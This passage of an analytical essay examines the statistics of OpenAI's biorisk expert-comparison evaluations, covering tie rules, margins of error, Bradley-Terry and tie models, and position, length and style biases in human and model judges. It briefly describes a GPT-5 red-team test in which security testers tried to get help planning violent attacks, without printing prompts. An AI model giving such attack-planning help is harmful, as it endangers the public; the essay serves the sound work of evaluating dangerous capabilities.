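Under the standard, developers should report the experts' specific fields as well as their education or experience, because "expert" can cover people whose knowledge has little to do with the threat. They should also report how they recruited the experts, how much time and what tools the experts had, and, for full marks, how long the experts actually spent. McCaslin and colleagues suggest setting conditions close to those of a potential attacker where possible, which would favour giving experts days rather than minutes.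 In their invented example of good reporting, experts earn $200 an hour plus a bonus of up to $200 for high scores, then rate their own effort in a survey. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a poorly motivated group can produce an artificially low baseline, which would make a model look more dangerous than it is.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend calculating in advance how many people a study needs. The human-participant study in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, had 20 participants, few enough for individual submissions to shift a group's average substantially. OpenAI's top-three rule is more sensitive to individual submissions than an average would be. Each selected answer is used in about a third of the comparisons on its question, so one exceptional expert can lower every model's win rate on that question. A larger group reduces this problem only up to a point, because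 the best three answers from 100 people are better than the best three from 25 and so set a higher standard.

The January 2024 study does fairly well by this list. OpenAI published the number of experts, their general qualifications, the time limit and the resources, but not the experts' fields of biology. The GPT-4o study, which supplied the answers, does badly because OpenAI described it in only one paragraph and a chart.

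### Which objection matters more

Both objections can be right, because they concern different comparisons. The selection puts the human answers near the top of what the group wrote, while the writing conditions lower the quality of everything the group wrote. In a group with varied backgrounds, the highest scores would tend to go to those who happened to know the subject and those who worked hardest, so the top-three rule also removes some of the damage done by non-specialists and half-hearted effort, though it can't restore details that nobody wrote down.

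Ranks show how often one answer should beat another, but not by how much. If 25 biologists all write similar answers, the top three may be only slightly better than the rest. OpenAI's scores on the tacit knowledge test give a rough idea of the gaps, assuming that both cards used the same group of experts. The 80th-percentile expert scored 6 points above the median expert, and the consensus scored another 17 points higher. That test was multiple-choice, and scores on written protocols could follow a different pattern, but these gaps suggest that an answer could be much better than the best individual ones.

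Evidence on effort supports the same conclusion. FutureHouse, a research organisation, found that experts scored about 60% on its hard multiple-choice test on DNA cloning. According to Righetti, FutureHouse argued that the experts would have done better if they had tried harder.

How far to trust a win rate therefore depends on the claim it is used to support. o1-preview's 72.4% win rate on accuracy is good evidence that the model writes better answers than most PhD biologists do in half an hour with a search engine, and the selection makes the published figures stronger evidence for this kind of claim than they look. Even a high win rate is weak evidence that a model matches a specialist who has a week and a reason to be thorough, because no such specialist wrote an answer. A 50% win rate probably corresponds to a level somewhere between the typical biologist and the well-prepared specialist,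 but OpenAI hasn't published enough to place it more exactly.

OpenAI could have measured how the selected expert answers compare with ordinary ones with little extra work, because it already had the answers that didn't make the top three. If it had mixed some of them into the comparisons in place of model answers, the same evaluators would have produced a win rate for ordinary experts against the selected ones, subject to the same noise and luck. A model's 51.5% win rate would be much more impressive if ordinary experts won 15% of the time than if they won 45%. A comparison with specialists would require new answers, but a few written without time pressure by people who work on the exact procedure would be enough for a rough estimate.

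## Computing a win rate, with ties and uncertainty

If every comparison ends in a win or a loss, a model's win rate is easy to calculate:

win rate = wins / (wins + losses)

Evaluators sometimes judge two answers equally good, but the formula doesn't account for ties. The win rate is also only an estimate, because different evaluators or questions would have produced a somewhat different number.

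### Four ways to count a tie

Suppose evaluators make 100 comparisons between a model's and an expert's procedures for measuring the protein in egg white. The model wins 50, ties 20 and loses 30. Four common rules turn those counts into four different win rates.

| Rule | Calculation | Win rate | Score at parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the ties | 50 / (50 + 30) | 62.5% | 50% |
| Count each tie as half a win | (50 + 10) / 100 | 60% | 50% |
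| Count ties as non-wins | 50 / 100 | 50% | 40% |
| Report wins plus ties | (50 + 20) / 100 | 70% | 60% |

The last column gives the score of a model that wins as often as it loses, if a fifth of its comparisons are still ties. Only the top two rules score that model at 50%. Those two rules always put the same side ahead, but dropping the ties makes any lead look bigger. In the original example, it puts the model 12.5 points above parity instead of 10.

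OpenAI doesn't say in its system cards whether evaluators in the biology comparisons could call a tie. It asked them which response "does better", which sounds like a forced choice. It also described o1-mini's 51% on understanding as competitive with the experts, which makes most sense if 50% means parity. Judging by this wording, OpenAI probably either didn't allow ties, dropped them, or counted each as half a win.

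The rule for counting ties matters most when a win rate is near 50%. Suppose a fifth of the comparisons behind GPT-4o's 51.5% on accuracy were ties. If OpenAI counted ties as half a win, GPT-4o won 41.5% of comparisons and lost 38.5%, which is close to even. If it counted them as non-wins, GPT-4o won 51.5% and lost 28.5%. If it counted them as wins, GPT-4o won 31.5% and lost 48.5%, so the experts were well ahead.

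When evaluators must pick a winner, ties still occur but aren't recorded. If evaluators with no preference pick at random, the expected win rate is the same as if each tie counted as half a win. If they tend to pick the answer they saw first, the ties bias the win rate.

OpenAI gave more detail about a different test in the o3-mini card, in which testers judged which model's answer was safest. Testers could always choose "I don't know" or mark the remaining answers as equally safe. An analyst should treat these two responses differently. "Equally safe" is a judgement about the answers and can reasonably count as half a win for each side. "I don't know" gives no information about the answers, so it is closer to missing data.

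### How GDPval reports ties

OpenAI later built a much larger test on the same principle. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared models' work with that of experienced professionals in 44 occupations, on tasks such as preparing a spreadsheet or a legal document. Graders from the same occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

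Graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. That figure includes ties, so it is easy to misread as near-parity. The professionals won the other 52.4% outright. If 10% of the comparisons were ties, Claude won only 37.6%, and the professionals led by almost 15 points.

Patwardhan and colleagues use other rules for ties elsewhere in the paper. For their estimates of time and cost savings, they define the win rate as how often graders rated the model's work better, which leaves ties out. When they measure agreement between graders, they score a tie as 0.5. Using different rules for different purposes is fine as long as readers know which one applies.

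Counting ties as successes makes sense for economic questions, because a company gains by getting equally good work for less money. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy, credits a tie with the full value of the task.

There is a good case for using the same rule in biorisk testing. If a model can write a protocol as good as one of the best expert answers, it hardly matters for safety whether the protocol is slightly better. The rule is also cautious, which suits a test meant to give early warning. But a tie can also mean that both answers were bad. The simplest solution is to publish the numbers of wins, ties and losses, so readers can apply whichever rule they prefer.

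GDPval also gives a rough idea of how reliable expert judgements of this kind are. Two graders who looked at the same piece of work agreed about 71% of the time. Suppose for simplicity that there are no ties, that one answer is always truly better, and that each grader independently picks the wrong one with probability *e*. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − *e*)² + *e*²

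An agreement rate of 71% then implies an error rate of about 18%, a little lower than the 25% assumed earlier for the biology evaluators. The true error rate could be higher, because graders who share a bias can agree and both be wrong.

### Pooling stages and handling refusals

OpenAI doesn't say how it weighted the stages when it combined them into one win rate. The simplest method is to divide total wins by total comparisons. A stage with twice as many comparisons then counts twice as much, regardless of its importance.

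Pooling comparisons across stages can reverse the order of two models if they faced different mixtures of stages. Suppose model A wins 64 of 80 comparisons at an easy stage and 8 of 20 at a hard stage, while model B wins 27 of 30 at the easy stage and 35 of 70 at the hard stage. Model B does better at both stages, by 90% to 80% and by 50% to 40%, but its pooled win rate is 62% and model A's is 72%. Averaging the two stages equally gives the right order, with 70% for B and 60% for A.

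OpenAI may well have given every model the same mixture, in which case this problem doesn't arise. Publishing the number of comparisons per stage would have been enough to show whether it did.

Refusals cause a similar problem. Suppose a released model refuses every question at two of the five stages and wins 70% of comparisons at the other three. Its overall win rate is 42% if refusals count as losses and 70% if the analyst leaves them out. The first figure measures how often someone asking plainly would get an answer better than the expert's, while the second measures how good the model's answers are when it gives them. The questions it answers may, however, be easier or harder than the ones it refuses.

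Either figure is useful if the developer explains it and publishes the refusal rate. Leaving out refusals without saying so would be misleading, because a model could keep a high win rate by answering only the questions it does well on. OpenAI withheld the pooled win rates for post-mitigation models, but it could have reported the refusal rate at each stage and the win rate at the stages where the models answered.

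Refusals might also affect the published figures. The pre-mitigation models may not have answered every question, since even the research-only GPT-4 refused occasionally. The GPT-4o row is the most doubtful because OpenAI labels that model inconsistently. If the model was the ordinary version, refused 10% of the questions and lost each of those comparisons, its 51.5% win rate on accuracy would correspond to about 57% on the questions it answered.

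### Margins of error

Readers have to work out margins of error for these comparisons themselves. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of AI testing from a researcher at Anthropic, gives the standard formula for results that are either a success or a failure. If a model wins a share *p* of *n* independent comparisons, then:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

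95% margin = 1.96 × standard error

It isn't entirely clear what *n* is, because each of the 5,575 comparisons from September 2024 involved three judgements. The 5,575 are probably pairs of answers, since the total would be divisible by three if OpenAI had counted every judgement separately and evaluators had made all three each time. If OpenAI split the pairs equally, as assumed earlier, each model version has 1,115. The formula then gives a margin of 2.6 percentage points for o1-preview's 72.4% on accuracy.

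That margin is too small because the comparisons weren't independent. Only 44 evaluators made them, or about 25 comparisons per evaluator for each model. An evaluator who likes detailed protocols will tend to favour the same side again and again, so 25 of their judgements contain less information than one judgement each from 25 people. The usual correction is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) attributes to the survey statistician Kish:

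design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1)

Here *m* is the number of comparisons per evaluator, and *ρ* is the correlation between judgements by the same evaluator. The judgements are independent if *ρ* is 0, but at a *ρ* of 1 each evaluator always gives the same verdict, so their *m* comparisons count as only one.

OpenAI hasn't published the data needed to estimate *ρ*. If *ρ* is a modest 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 24.3, or about 3.4, so the 1,115 comparisons carry as much information as about 325 independent ones. The margin grows by the square root of 3.4, from 2.6 points to about 4.9. Such corrections are often large. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test.

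| Result | Win rate | Simple margin | Margin with *ρ* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, accuracy | 72.4% | ±2.6 | ±4.9 |
| GPT-4o, accuracy | 51.5% | ±2.9 | ±5.4 |
| GPT-4o, understanding | 61.2% | ±2.9 | ±5.3 |
| GPT-4o, ease of execution | 54.1% | ±2.9 | ±5.4 |

o1-preview's lead over the experts on accuracy is safe under either margin. GPT-4o's result on accuracy is compatible with parity under both. On ease of execution, GPT-4o looks slightly better than the experts with the simple margin, but not with the wider one.

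GPT-4o's 61.2% on understanding is clearly above 50% in both columns, although OpenAI called it "competitive". If evaluators could not call ties, or if OpenAI dropped or split them, GPT-4o's answers were easier to understand than the experts' by more than chance variation among evaluators would explain.

The difference between two models' win rates has a larger margin than either rate alone, because both rates are uncertain. o1-preview's 21-point lead over GPT-4o on accuracy has a margin of about 7 points with *ρ* = 0.1, so it is very unlikely to be noise from the evaluators. o1's 75% is only 2.6 points above o1-preview's 72.4%. If o1 also had about 1,115 comparisons, even the simple margin on that difference would be 3.6 points, so the gain could be noise.

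OpenAI could calculate narrower margins of error for these differences than outsiders can, because it has the individual results. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question, since a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, and that shared difficulty cancels out.

### Why few questions matter more than few comparisons

All these margins treat the questions as fixed, so they show how much the result might change with other evaluators but not with other questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, calls performance on the questions in a test "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". *New Report*, NIST's summary of that work, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark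 accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

The second is what matters for risk, since someone planning an attack would not ask only OpenAI's questions. OpenAI may also have used very few questions. When it describes the rubric-graded test in the same card, it refers to "each of the four physical success biothreat information questions" and then lists four stages, which suggests one question per stage. Adding one for ideation would bring the total to five.

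If a model's true win rate varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, it might win 90% of comparisons on one question and 50% on another. The average over five randomly drawn questions then has a standard error of 20 / √5, or about 9 points, before accounting for disagreement between evaluators. The multiplier of 1.96 is too small for so few questions, and the correct value from the *t*-distribution, 2.78, gives a margin of about 25 points.

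Ten times as many comparisons on the same five questions would barely change that margin, but spreading OpenAI's original 1,115 comparisons over 50 questions would reduce it to about 6 points. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, collecting two answers to each question instead of one reduces the variance by a third. Even an unlimited number of answers can't reduce it by more than two-thirds, and any further reduction requires more questions.

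GDPval shows the benefit of spreading comparisons across more tasks. For each model, it had nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks. That total of 1,980 is less than twice the estimated 1,115 in the biology test.

The 25-point figure is only an illustration. OpenAI didn't draw its questions at random, and if it used one per stage, some of the variation between them would reflect real differences between stages rather than luck in choosing questions, so the true margin could be smaller. But with one question per stage, nobody can tell how much of the variation comes from the stage and how much from the question. Statistical formulas can't fix this, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that standard intervals are unreliable for small tests, including those with clustered questions.

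For some of its automated tests, OpenAI calculates intervals by resampling the model's attempts while treating the questions as fixed. It warned in the o3-mini card that this method can understate the uncertainty when a dataset is very small. The same limitation applies to the expert comparisons.

There is therefore strong evidence that o1-preview beat the experts on this set of questions. The evidence that it would beat them on a new set is weaker, and depends mostly on how many questions OpenAI used and how much the results varied from question to question.

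### Predicting a match between two models

The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model for contests between pairs, can predict how two AI models would do against each other from their win rates against the experts. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) traces it to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. It is also the basis of the Elo ratings used in chess.

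The model gives each competitor a single positive number for its strength. If the strengths are *a* and *b*, then:

probability that *a* beats *b* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Only the ratio of strengths matters, so the experts' strength can be set at 1. A model's strength is then its number of wins per loss against them. For o1-preview that is 72.4 / 27.6, or 2.62, and for GPT-4o it is 51.5 / 48.5, or 1.06. These strengths imply that o1-preview would win about 71% of direct comparisons with GPT-4o on accuracy, since 2.62 / (2.62 + 1.06) is about 0.71. With the wider margins above, the plausible range is roughly 64% to 77%.

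The same arithmetic applies to the o3-mini safety comparison. Testers who rated their own conversations preferred o3-mini to GPT-4o 73.3% of the time and o1 to GPT-4o 71.8% of the time. Those two rates imply that o3-mini would beat o1 in 51.9% of comparisons, which is the rate OpenAI reported. OpenAI computed all three rates with the Bradley-Terry model, so the match doesn't confirm the model's assumptions.

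The prediction assumes that one number captures everything relevant about a competitor. The erratic and steady models described earlier violate this assumption. The steady model's 90% win rate against the experts gives it a strength of 9, and the erratic model's 75% gives it a strength of 3. Bradley-Terry therefore predicts that the steady model will win 75% of direct comparisons, but it loses 75% of them.

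Preferences can also be circular. An evaluator might prefer A's answer to B's for its detail, B's to C's for its clarity and C's to A's for its simpler method. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) points out that no set of scores can explain such a pattern well, and that fitting one anyway can distort the ranking. Comparing each model only with the experts can't reveal circular preferences, because no two models are compared directly.

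Pooling questions can also hide differences that change the statistical model's predictions. Suppose the expert answers to half the questions were so weak that both o1-preview and GPT-4o beat them every time, and that on the other half o1-preview won 45% of comparisons and GPT-4o won 3%. Their overall rates would be close to the published ones. But the statistical model would predict that o1-preview wins 96% of direct comparisons on the harder half, and it could make no prediction for the easier half, because neither language model ever lost there.

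The 71% is therefore a reasonable guess if both models were fairly consistent and the experts' answers were about equally strong on every question. Both conditions are hard to check without the individual results.

### Statistical models that allow ties

The Bradley-Terry model does not allow for ties, but two well-known extensions each add a parameter, *ν*, that controls how common ties are.

Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that a judge can't detect small differences. If the gap between two answers is below some threshold, the judge calls a tie. With *a* for the model's strength and *b* for the expert's:

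probability of a win = *a* / (*a* + *νb*)

probability of a tie = (*ν*² − 1)*ab* / [(*a* + *νb*)(*νa* + *b*)]

A value of *ν* = 1 means that the judge notices every difference, and the formulas reduce to Bradley-Terry. Larger values produce more ties.

Davidson (1970) treated a tie as a third outcome, with a weight based on the geometric mean of the two strengths, √(*ab*):

probability of a win = *a* / (*a* + *b* + *ν*√(*ab*))

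probability of a tie = *ν*√(*ab*) / (*a* + *b* + *ν*√(*ab*))

Here *ν* = 0 means no ties. In both models, ties are most likely between equal opponents. The models differ mainly in that only Davidson's keeps the ratio of wins to losses equal to the ratio of strengths (*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, 2024).

Both models can fit the example of 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses exactly. Davidson's gives an *a*/*b* of 50/30, or 1.67, which corresponds to a win rate of 62.5% in a contest without ties, the same as dropping the ties. Rao and Kupper's gives an *a*/*b* of about 1.53, which corresponds to 60.4%, close to the 60% from counting each tie as half a win. In this example, then, the two simple rules that put parity at 50% give results close to those of the models.

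The elaborate models don't always do better in practice either. Ameli and colleagues applied them to Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on pairs of chatbot answers, and found errors of more than 10% in predicting ties. A single value of *ν* couldn't describe every pair of chatbots, and letting it vary between pairs made the errors far smaller. Davidson's model also did significantly worse than simple rules, such as splitting or ignoring ties, in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022).

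Tie models are most useful when many competitors are compared in many combinations. The biology evaluations compared every model with the same small set of expert answers, so readers could learn nearly as much from each model's counts of wins, ties and losses as from a fitted tie model.

### The attack-planning comparison for GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes a pairwise comparison with the kind of statistics missing from the biology results. OpenAI recruited 25 testers with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security, and asked them to try to get help with planning violent attacks. The testers saw answers from gpt-5-thinking and the older o3 side by side, without knowing which model wrote each one, and rated which was safer. A win in this test therefore means that a model was less useful to an attacker, whereas a win in the biology comparisons means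 that it was more capable.

gpt-5-thinking won 65.1% of the time, with a 95% interval from 63.7% to 66.5%. o3 won the remaining 34.9%. The two rates add up to 100%, so the testers either couldn't call ties or OpenAI dropped or split them.

The interval is very narrow for a test with 25 people. The simple formula gives a margin of 1.4 points for about 4,450 independent ratings, or 178 per tester. OpenAI normalised the ratings by conversation and by user, which may stop the busiest testers from dominating the result, but it doesn't explain how it calculated the interval. If it treated the ratings as independent, but each tester's ratings have a correlation of 0.1, the margin should be about 6 points. gpt-5-thinking would still be clearly ahead, with an interval from about 59% to 71%.

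OpenAI also reported an effect size, Cohen's *h*, of 0.61 and described it as large. Cohen's *h* measures the gap between two proportions:

*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂

The formula gives an *h* of 0.61 for 65.1% and 34.9%, so OpenAI must have compared the winner's rate with the loser's. This counts the same lead twice, because every comparison that gpt-5-thinking wins is one that o3 loses. It is more natural to compare 65.1% with the 50% that two equally safe models would score, which gives an *h* of about 0.31.

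By Cohen's rough guide, an *h* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The corrected value is therefore between small and medium, and even 0.61 is below large. In the biology comparisons, o1-preview's 72.4% on accuracy has an *h* of about 0.46 when measured against 50%. OpenAI's method would have doubled it to 0.93.

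## Position, length and style effects on the evaluators

Margins of error cover chance, and a developer can shrink them by collecting more judgements. Bias in the evaluators is a different problem, because ten times as many comparisons would only repeat it ten times as often. Four kinds of bias could affect a choice between a model's protocol and an expert's:

- Position bias is a tendency to prefer an answer because of where or when it appears, for example on the left or first.
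- Length bias is a tendency to prefer the longer answer even when the extra text adds nothing.
- Evaluators may prefer fluent or confident prose, whether or not the content is correct.
- Evaluators may recognise that a machine wrote one of the answers, and judge it more kindly or more harshly for that reason.

Position bias is the easiest to deal with because the order of the answers is unrelated to their content, and a developer can change it. The other three biases come from the text and are hard to separate from real differences in quality.

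The biorisk sections of OpenAI's system cards don't report whether the company randomised the order of the two answers, or whether evaluators knew which one was the model's. OpenAI may have taken both precautions, since they are standard. *A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality*, a medical study with a similar design, reports that its evaluators were blinded, that answers were randomly allocated and that ties were not allowed.

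### What a fixed order does to a win rate

Statisticians can add an order effect to the Bradley-Terry model as an extra term, a method that *DIAL* (2026) credits to Davidson and Beaver in 1977. The term works on the log-odds scale:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Suppose evaluators without position bias would prefer the model's answer 73.1% of the time, a log-odds of 1.0. Suppose also coming first adds 0.5 to an answer's log-odds of winning and coming second subtracts 0.5.

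| Order | Log-odds | Observed win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model always first | 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 81.8% |
| Model always second | 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 62.2% |
| Random order | Half of each | 72.0% |

The model gains 8.7 points when its answer comes first and loses 10.9 when it comes second, so its win rate could differ by almost 20 points depending only on the order of the answers. Randomising the order removes most of this error, but leaves a gap of 1.1 points because the loss is larger than the gain. The remaining error always pulls the win rate towards 50%, so it makes a strong model look slightly weaker.

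Showing every pair in both orders, which researchers call counterbalancing, also measures the effect. The analyst converts the 81.8% and the 62.2% back to log-odds, which are 1.5 and 0.5. Half their sum is the true preference, (1.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.0, and half their difference is the order effect, (1.5 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.5. A person who sees the same pair twice may remember the first verdict, so it's better to give the two orders to different evaluators. If OpenAI randomised and recorded the order, it can already estimate the average effect. With about 1,115 comparisons per model, the simple margin on a 20-point gap would be only 5 points.

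The first version of *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reported 94.9% accuracy for an automatic evaluator, but the test always put the better reply first. When each pair was shown in both orders, the evaluator chose the first reply both times in 75.8% of pairs, so most of its apparent skill was position bias.

If OpenAI showed the answers in a fixed order and the position effect was as large as 0.5 in log-odds, GPT-4o's 51.5% win rate on accuracy could reflect a true preference anywhere from 39% to 64%. For o1-preview's 72.4%, the range would be 61% to 81%, which is still above parity. The comparison between the two models is more reliable than either figure, because a fixed order would have pushed both win rates in the same direction and so can't explain why o1-preview did so much better than GPT-4o.

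### How much order affects people

Human judges seem to have modest position biases, although nobody has published a measurement for biologists comparing protocols. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports choices between two chatbot responses, usually from three to five annotators per task. The annotators had to pick a winner unless neither response was valid. In the combined verdicts, the second response won 41.6% of tasks and the first won 36.5%. Among tasks with a winner, the second response won 53.3%, or about 0.13 in log-odds.

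Even 0.13 may be too high because, as Wang and colleagues note, stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Annotators also rated the second responses about 5 points higher for helpfulness, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, since they rated both responses in the same task and order could have affected those ratings too. If the order were fixed, an effect of 0.13 would move GPT-4o's accuracy result by about 3 points, enough to change which side was ahead, but would barely matter for o1-preview.

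*PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual study, tested for position bias more directly by repeating 10% of its comparisons with the options swapped. On average, human verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time. Some of the changes were presumably ordinary inconsistency, so position bias explains only part of them.

Position has had larger effects where people choose from a list. In August 2009, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange began to shuffle equally rated answers instead of listing them from oldest to newest. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) reports that users were up to 30% more likely to choose older answers when those came first than when the order was random. The preference for the first answer grew with the number of answers on the page, so a choice between two should be less affected. People browsing a website also have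 less reason than a paid evaluator to read to the end.

Order effects can also depend on an item's quality. In an experiment for *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 workers scored the same five items in every possible order. When they came later, the two worst items scored lower and the best item scored somewhat higher. Workers had seen more of the other items by then and could tell good from bad more accurately.

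This test involved scoring items one after another rather than choosing between pairs, but a similar problem could affect OpenAI's evaluators. Each judged many pairs, and their standards may have changed as they learned what the answers were like. If they judged one model's answers early and another's late, the two win rates would reflect different standards. Shuffling the answers within each pair wouldn't solve this, so the order of the comparisons needs randomising too.

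### How much order affects language models

Language models that act as judges often show much larger position bias than human evaluators do. OpenAI's evaluators were people, so figures for model judges should not be used to correct its win rates, but they matter to anyone who wants to replace the biologists with a model.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, showed four model judges pairs of summaries of 200 news articles, in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, they chose the same position both times, and so contradicted themselves, on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout. They usually favoured the position next to the article. Letting the judges call a tie and having them reason through each criterion before deciding cut the disagreements between orders by 44% to 65%.

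Other recent studies also found position effects. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) kept their verdicts after the order was swapped in only 64.8% of comparisons on average. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026), judges comparing two images were 7 to 43 percentage points more likely to pick the human-preferred image when it came first. Judging each pair in both orders instead of one random order raised accuracy by about 2 to 6 points for four of the five judges and made no real difference for the fifth, which had the smallest position bias.

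The direction of position bias can differ between studies even for the same model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini gave the first response a majority on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, the same model's verdict depended on order in 329 cases and favoured the later answer in 273 of them. A correction taken from one study could therefore make another study's results worse.

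Position bias isn't always large. *AgentLens* (2026) had a model compare the work of coding agents in both orders and found that order mattered less than the difference between the agents, at least in its two aggregate checks. Position bias can also affect judges that score one answer at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order in which a rubric listed the possible scores influenced six model judges.

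### Longer and more confident answers

Length is probably a bigger concern than position for the biology comparisons, because the difference in length is likely to favour the same side almost every time. OpenAI said in January 2024 that model-assisted answers were longer and that people don't record every detail they find. Its later comparisons used answers from people who had only the internet. OpenAI's cards don't give the length of either side's answers.

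People tend to choose longer answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat platform where users compare two responses without knowing which models wrote them. A response won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) longer than the other response, and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Users also preferred responses that had more formatting and responses that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that users associated the wait with more careful thought.

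Those were mostly everyday conversations, and the longer response may often have been the better one. The same problem applies to *PRIMEAPE*, where people chose the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons and model judges in 64.9%.

Experts may be less easily impressed by length. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), six Rwandan clinicians rated answers to health workers' questions. When an answer was one standard deviation longer, the odds of a higher rating rose by only 20% for the clinicians, and by 11% to 238% for the five model judges. But the clinicians rated answers on 11 specific criteria and discussed their disagreements, while OpenAI's evaluators chose between two answers on three broad criteria. Length could matter more for OpenAI's evaluators, because a short answer looks incomplete next to a long one.

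There is less evidence on the effect of confident prose. In *PARIKSHA*, when people had marked both answers as containing made-up information, human evaluators still picked a winner in 53% of cases, and the model judge did in 87%. One bad answer can be better than another, so these choices weren't necessarily mistakes, but they show how a confident fabrication could win a comparison.

In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit et al., 2026), five hospital doctors rated answers about their own difficult cases. Their satisfaction didn't correlate with how accurate or relevant the cited literature was. These were specialists reading about their own patients, so there's little reason to expect a biologist to do better with a protocol from an unfamiliar field. However, the doctors may have judged the medical advice well without checking the citations.

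### Recognising the model's answer

Evaluators may be able to tell which answer is the model's even when the labels are hidden. Every pair in OpenAI's comparisons contained one human answer and one model answer, and evaluators had many chances to learn the difference. *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* hid the sources and shuffled the answers, partly to stop evaluators from memorising each model's style. Shuffling helps less when the style is obvious, as it was with some models in the GDPval study.

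It is unclear whether recognising the source of an answer would lead evaluators to favour the model or the human expert. In the study by Williams and colleagues, clinicians had 2.65 times the odds of giving a higher rating when a fellow clinician had written the answer. They may have favoured a familiar style, or the local clinicians may have given better advice for Rwanda. If OpenAI's biologists had a similar bias towards human experts, the model's published win rates would be too low.

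Ben Shitrit and colleagues found no difference between doctors' ratings of model answers with and without blinding. This is weak evidence that blinding doesn't matter, because the blinded and unblinded stages also differed in other ways. In the unblinded stage, the doctors questioned the models directly, asking up to ten questions per case. In the blinded stage, they submitted new cases and rated answers that researchers had obtained for them.

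A developer could check whether blinding worked by asking evaluators, after each verdict, to guess which answer a model wrote. If they were right about half the time, recognition couldn't have affected the verdicts much. Adding some pairs with two human answers would also help, because evaluators could no longer assume that a model wrote one answer in every pair.

### What reformatting can and can't fix

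OpenAI's only stated precaution against these effects was to format the expert answers to control for stylistic differences. This is worth doing because appearance can affect even trained judges. No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* draws on the company's experience of comparing school essays in pairs. It attributes every large disagreement between teachers and a language model to teacher error, mostly caused by handwriting bias. Typing out the essays would have removed that bias, just as reformatting removes differences in fonts, headings, numbering and stray spelling mistakes.

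Reformatting an expert's answer can't add details the expert never wrote down. An editor can turn "dilute and mix" into step 2 of a numbered list, but it will still be three words beside the model's full paragraph. Adding the volumes would make the comparison a fairer test of what experts know, but the answer would no longer be the one that won a top-three score. Reformatting also leaves the tone unchanged, so an expert who wrote "roughly 1 in 200, check this" will still sound less certain than a model that gives an exact figure.

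Setting the same limits for experts and models before either writes is a cleaner solution. In *Guideline‐augmented prompting improves comparative preference and response consistency*, three anaesthesiologists answered questions under the same instructions and length limits as the models, and nobody edited their answers. OpenAI's expert answers already existed, so OpenAI could only have set limits for the models.

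Models don't reliably keep to a word count when asked. Zarei and colleagues tested four models, whose first drafts were within 10% of the target length between 7% and 60% of the time. The researchers then had a program count the words and send drafts back until they fit the target. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner before this length control and 57% afterwards. The average difference in length between winner and loser fell from 13 or 14 words to about one. The judges were models, so the size of the drop may not apply to people, but the procedure would work just as well with human evaluators.

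A biorisk test is supposed to measure the most a model can do, but a model that has to match a hurried expert's 300 words may leave out information it could have given. OpenAI could have run the comparison with and without a length limit and used the unrestricted version for its safety decisions. The difference between the two win rates would show how much the extra text mattered, though not whether evaluators were right to value it.

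When Ben Shitrit and colleagues gave human and model answers a similar layout, length and language style, the doctors rated the human answers slightly higher for reliability, new information and clarity. The models included GPT-4o and o1, which also appear in OpenAI's comparisons. In *Towards Expert-Level* (2023), by contrast, physicians preferred answers from the medical model Med-PaLM 2 to other physicians' answers on eight of nine criteria.

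Standardising the style may not explain the whole difference, because the human answers were probably stronger as well. Trained researchers wrote them after a literature search and cited about 16 papers in each. The sample also had only 25 human answers, and none of the three advantages would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the eight questions on the form.

### Statistical style control

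A developer who can't standardise the answers can try to remove the effect of style afterwards. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, did this for the public leaderboard by adding style to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + *γ* × style difference

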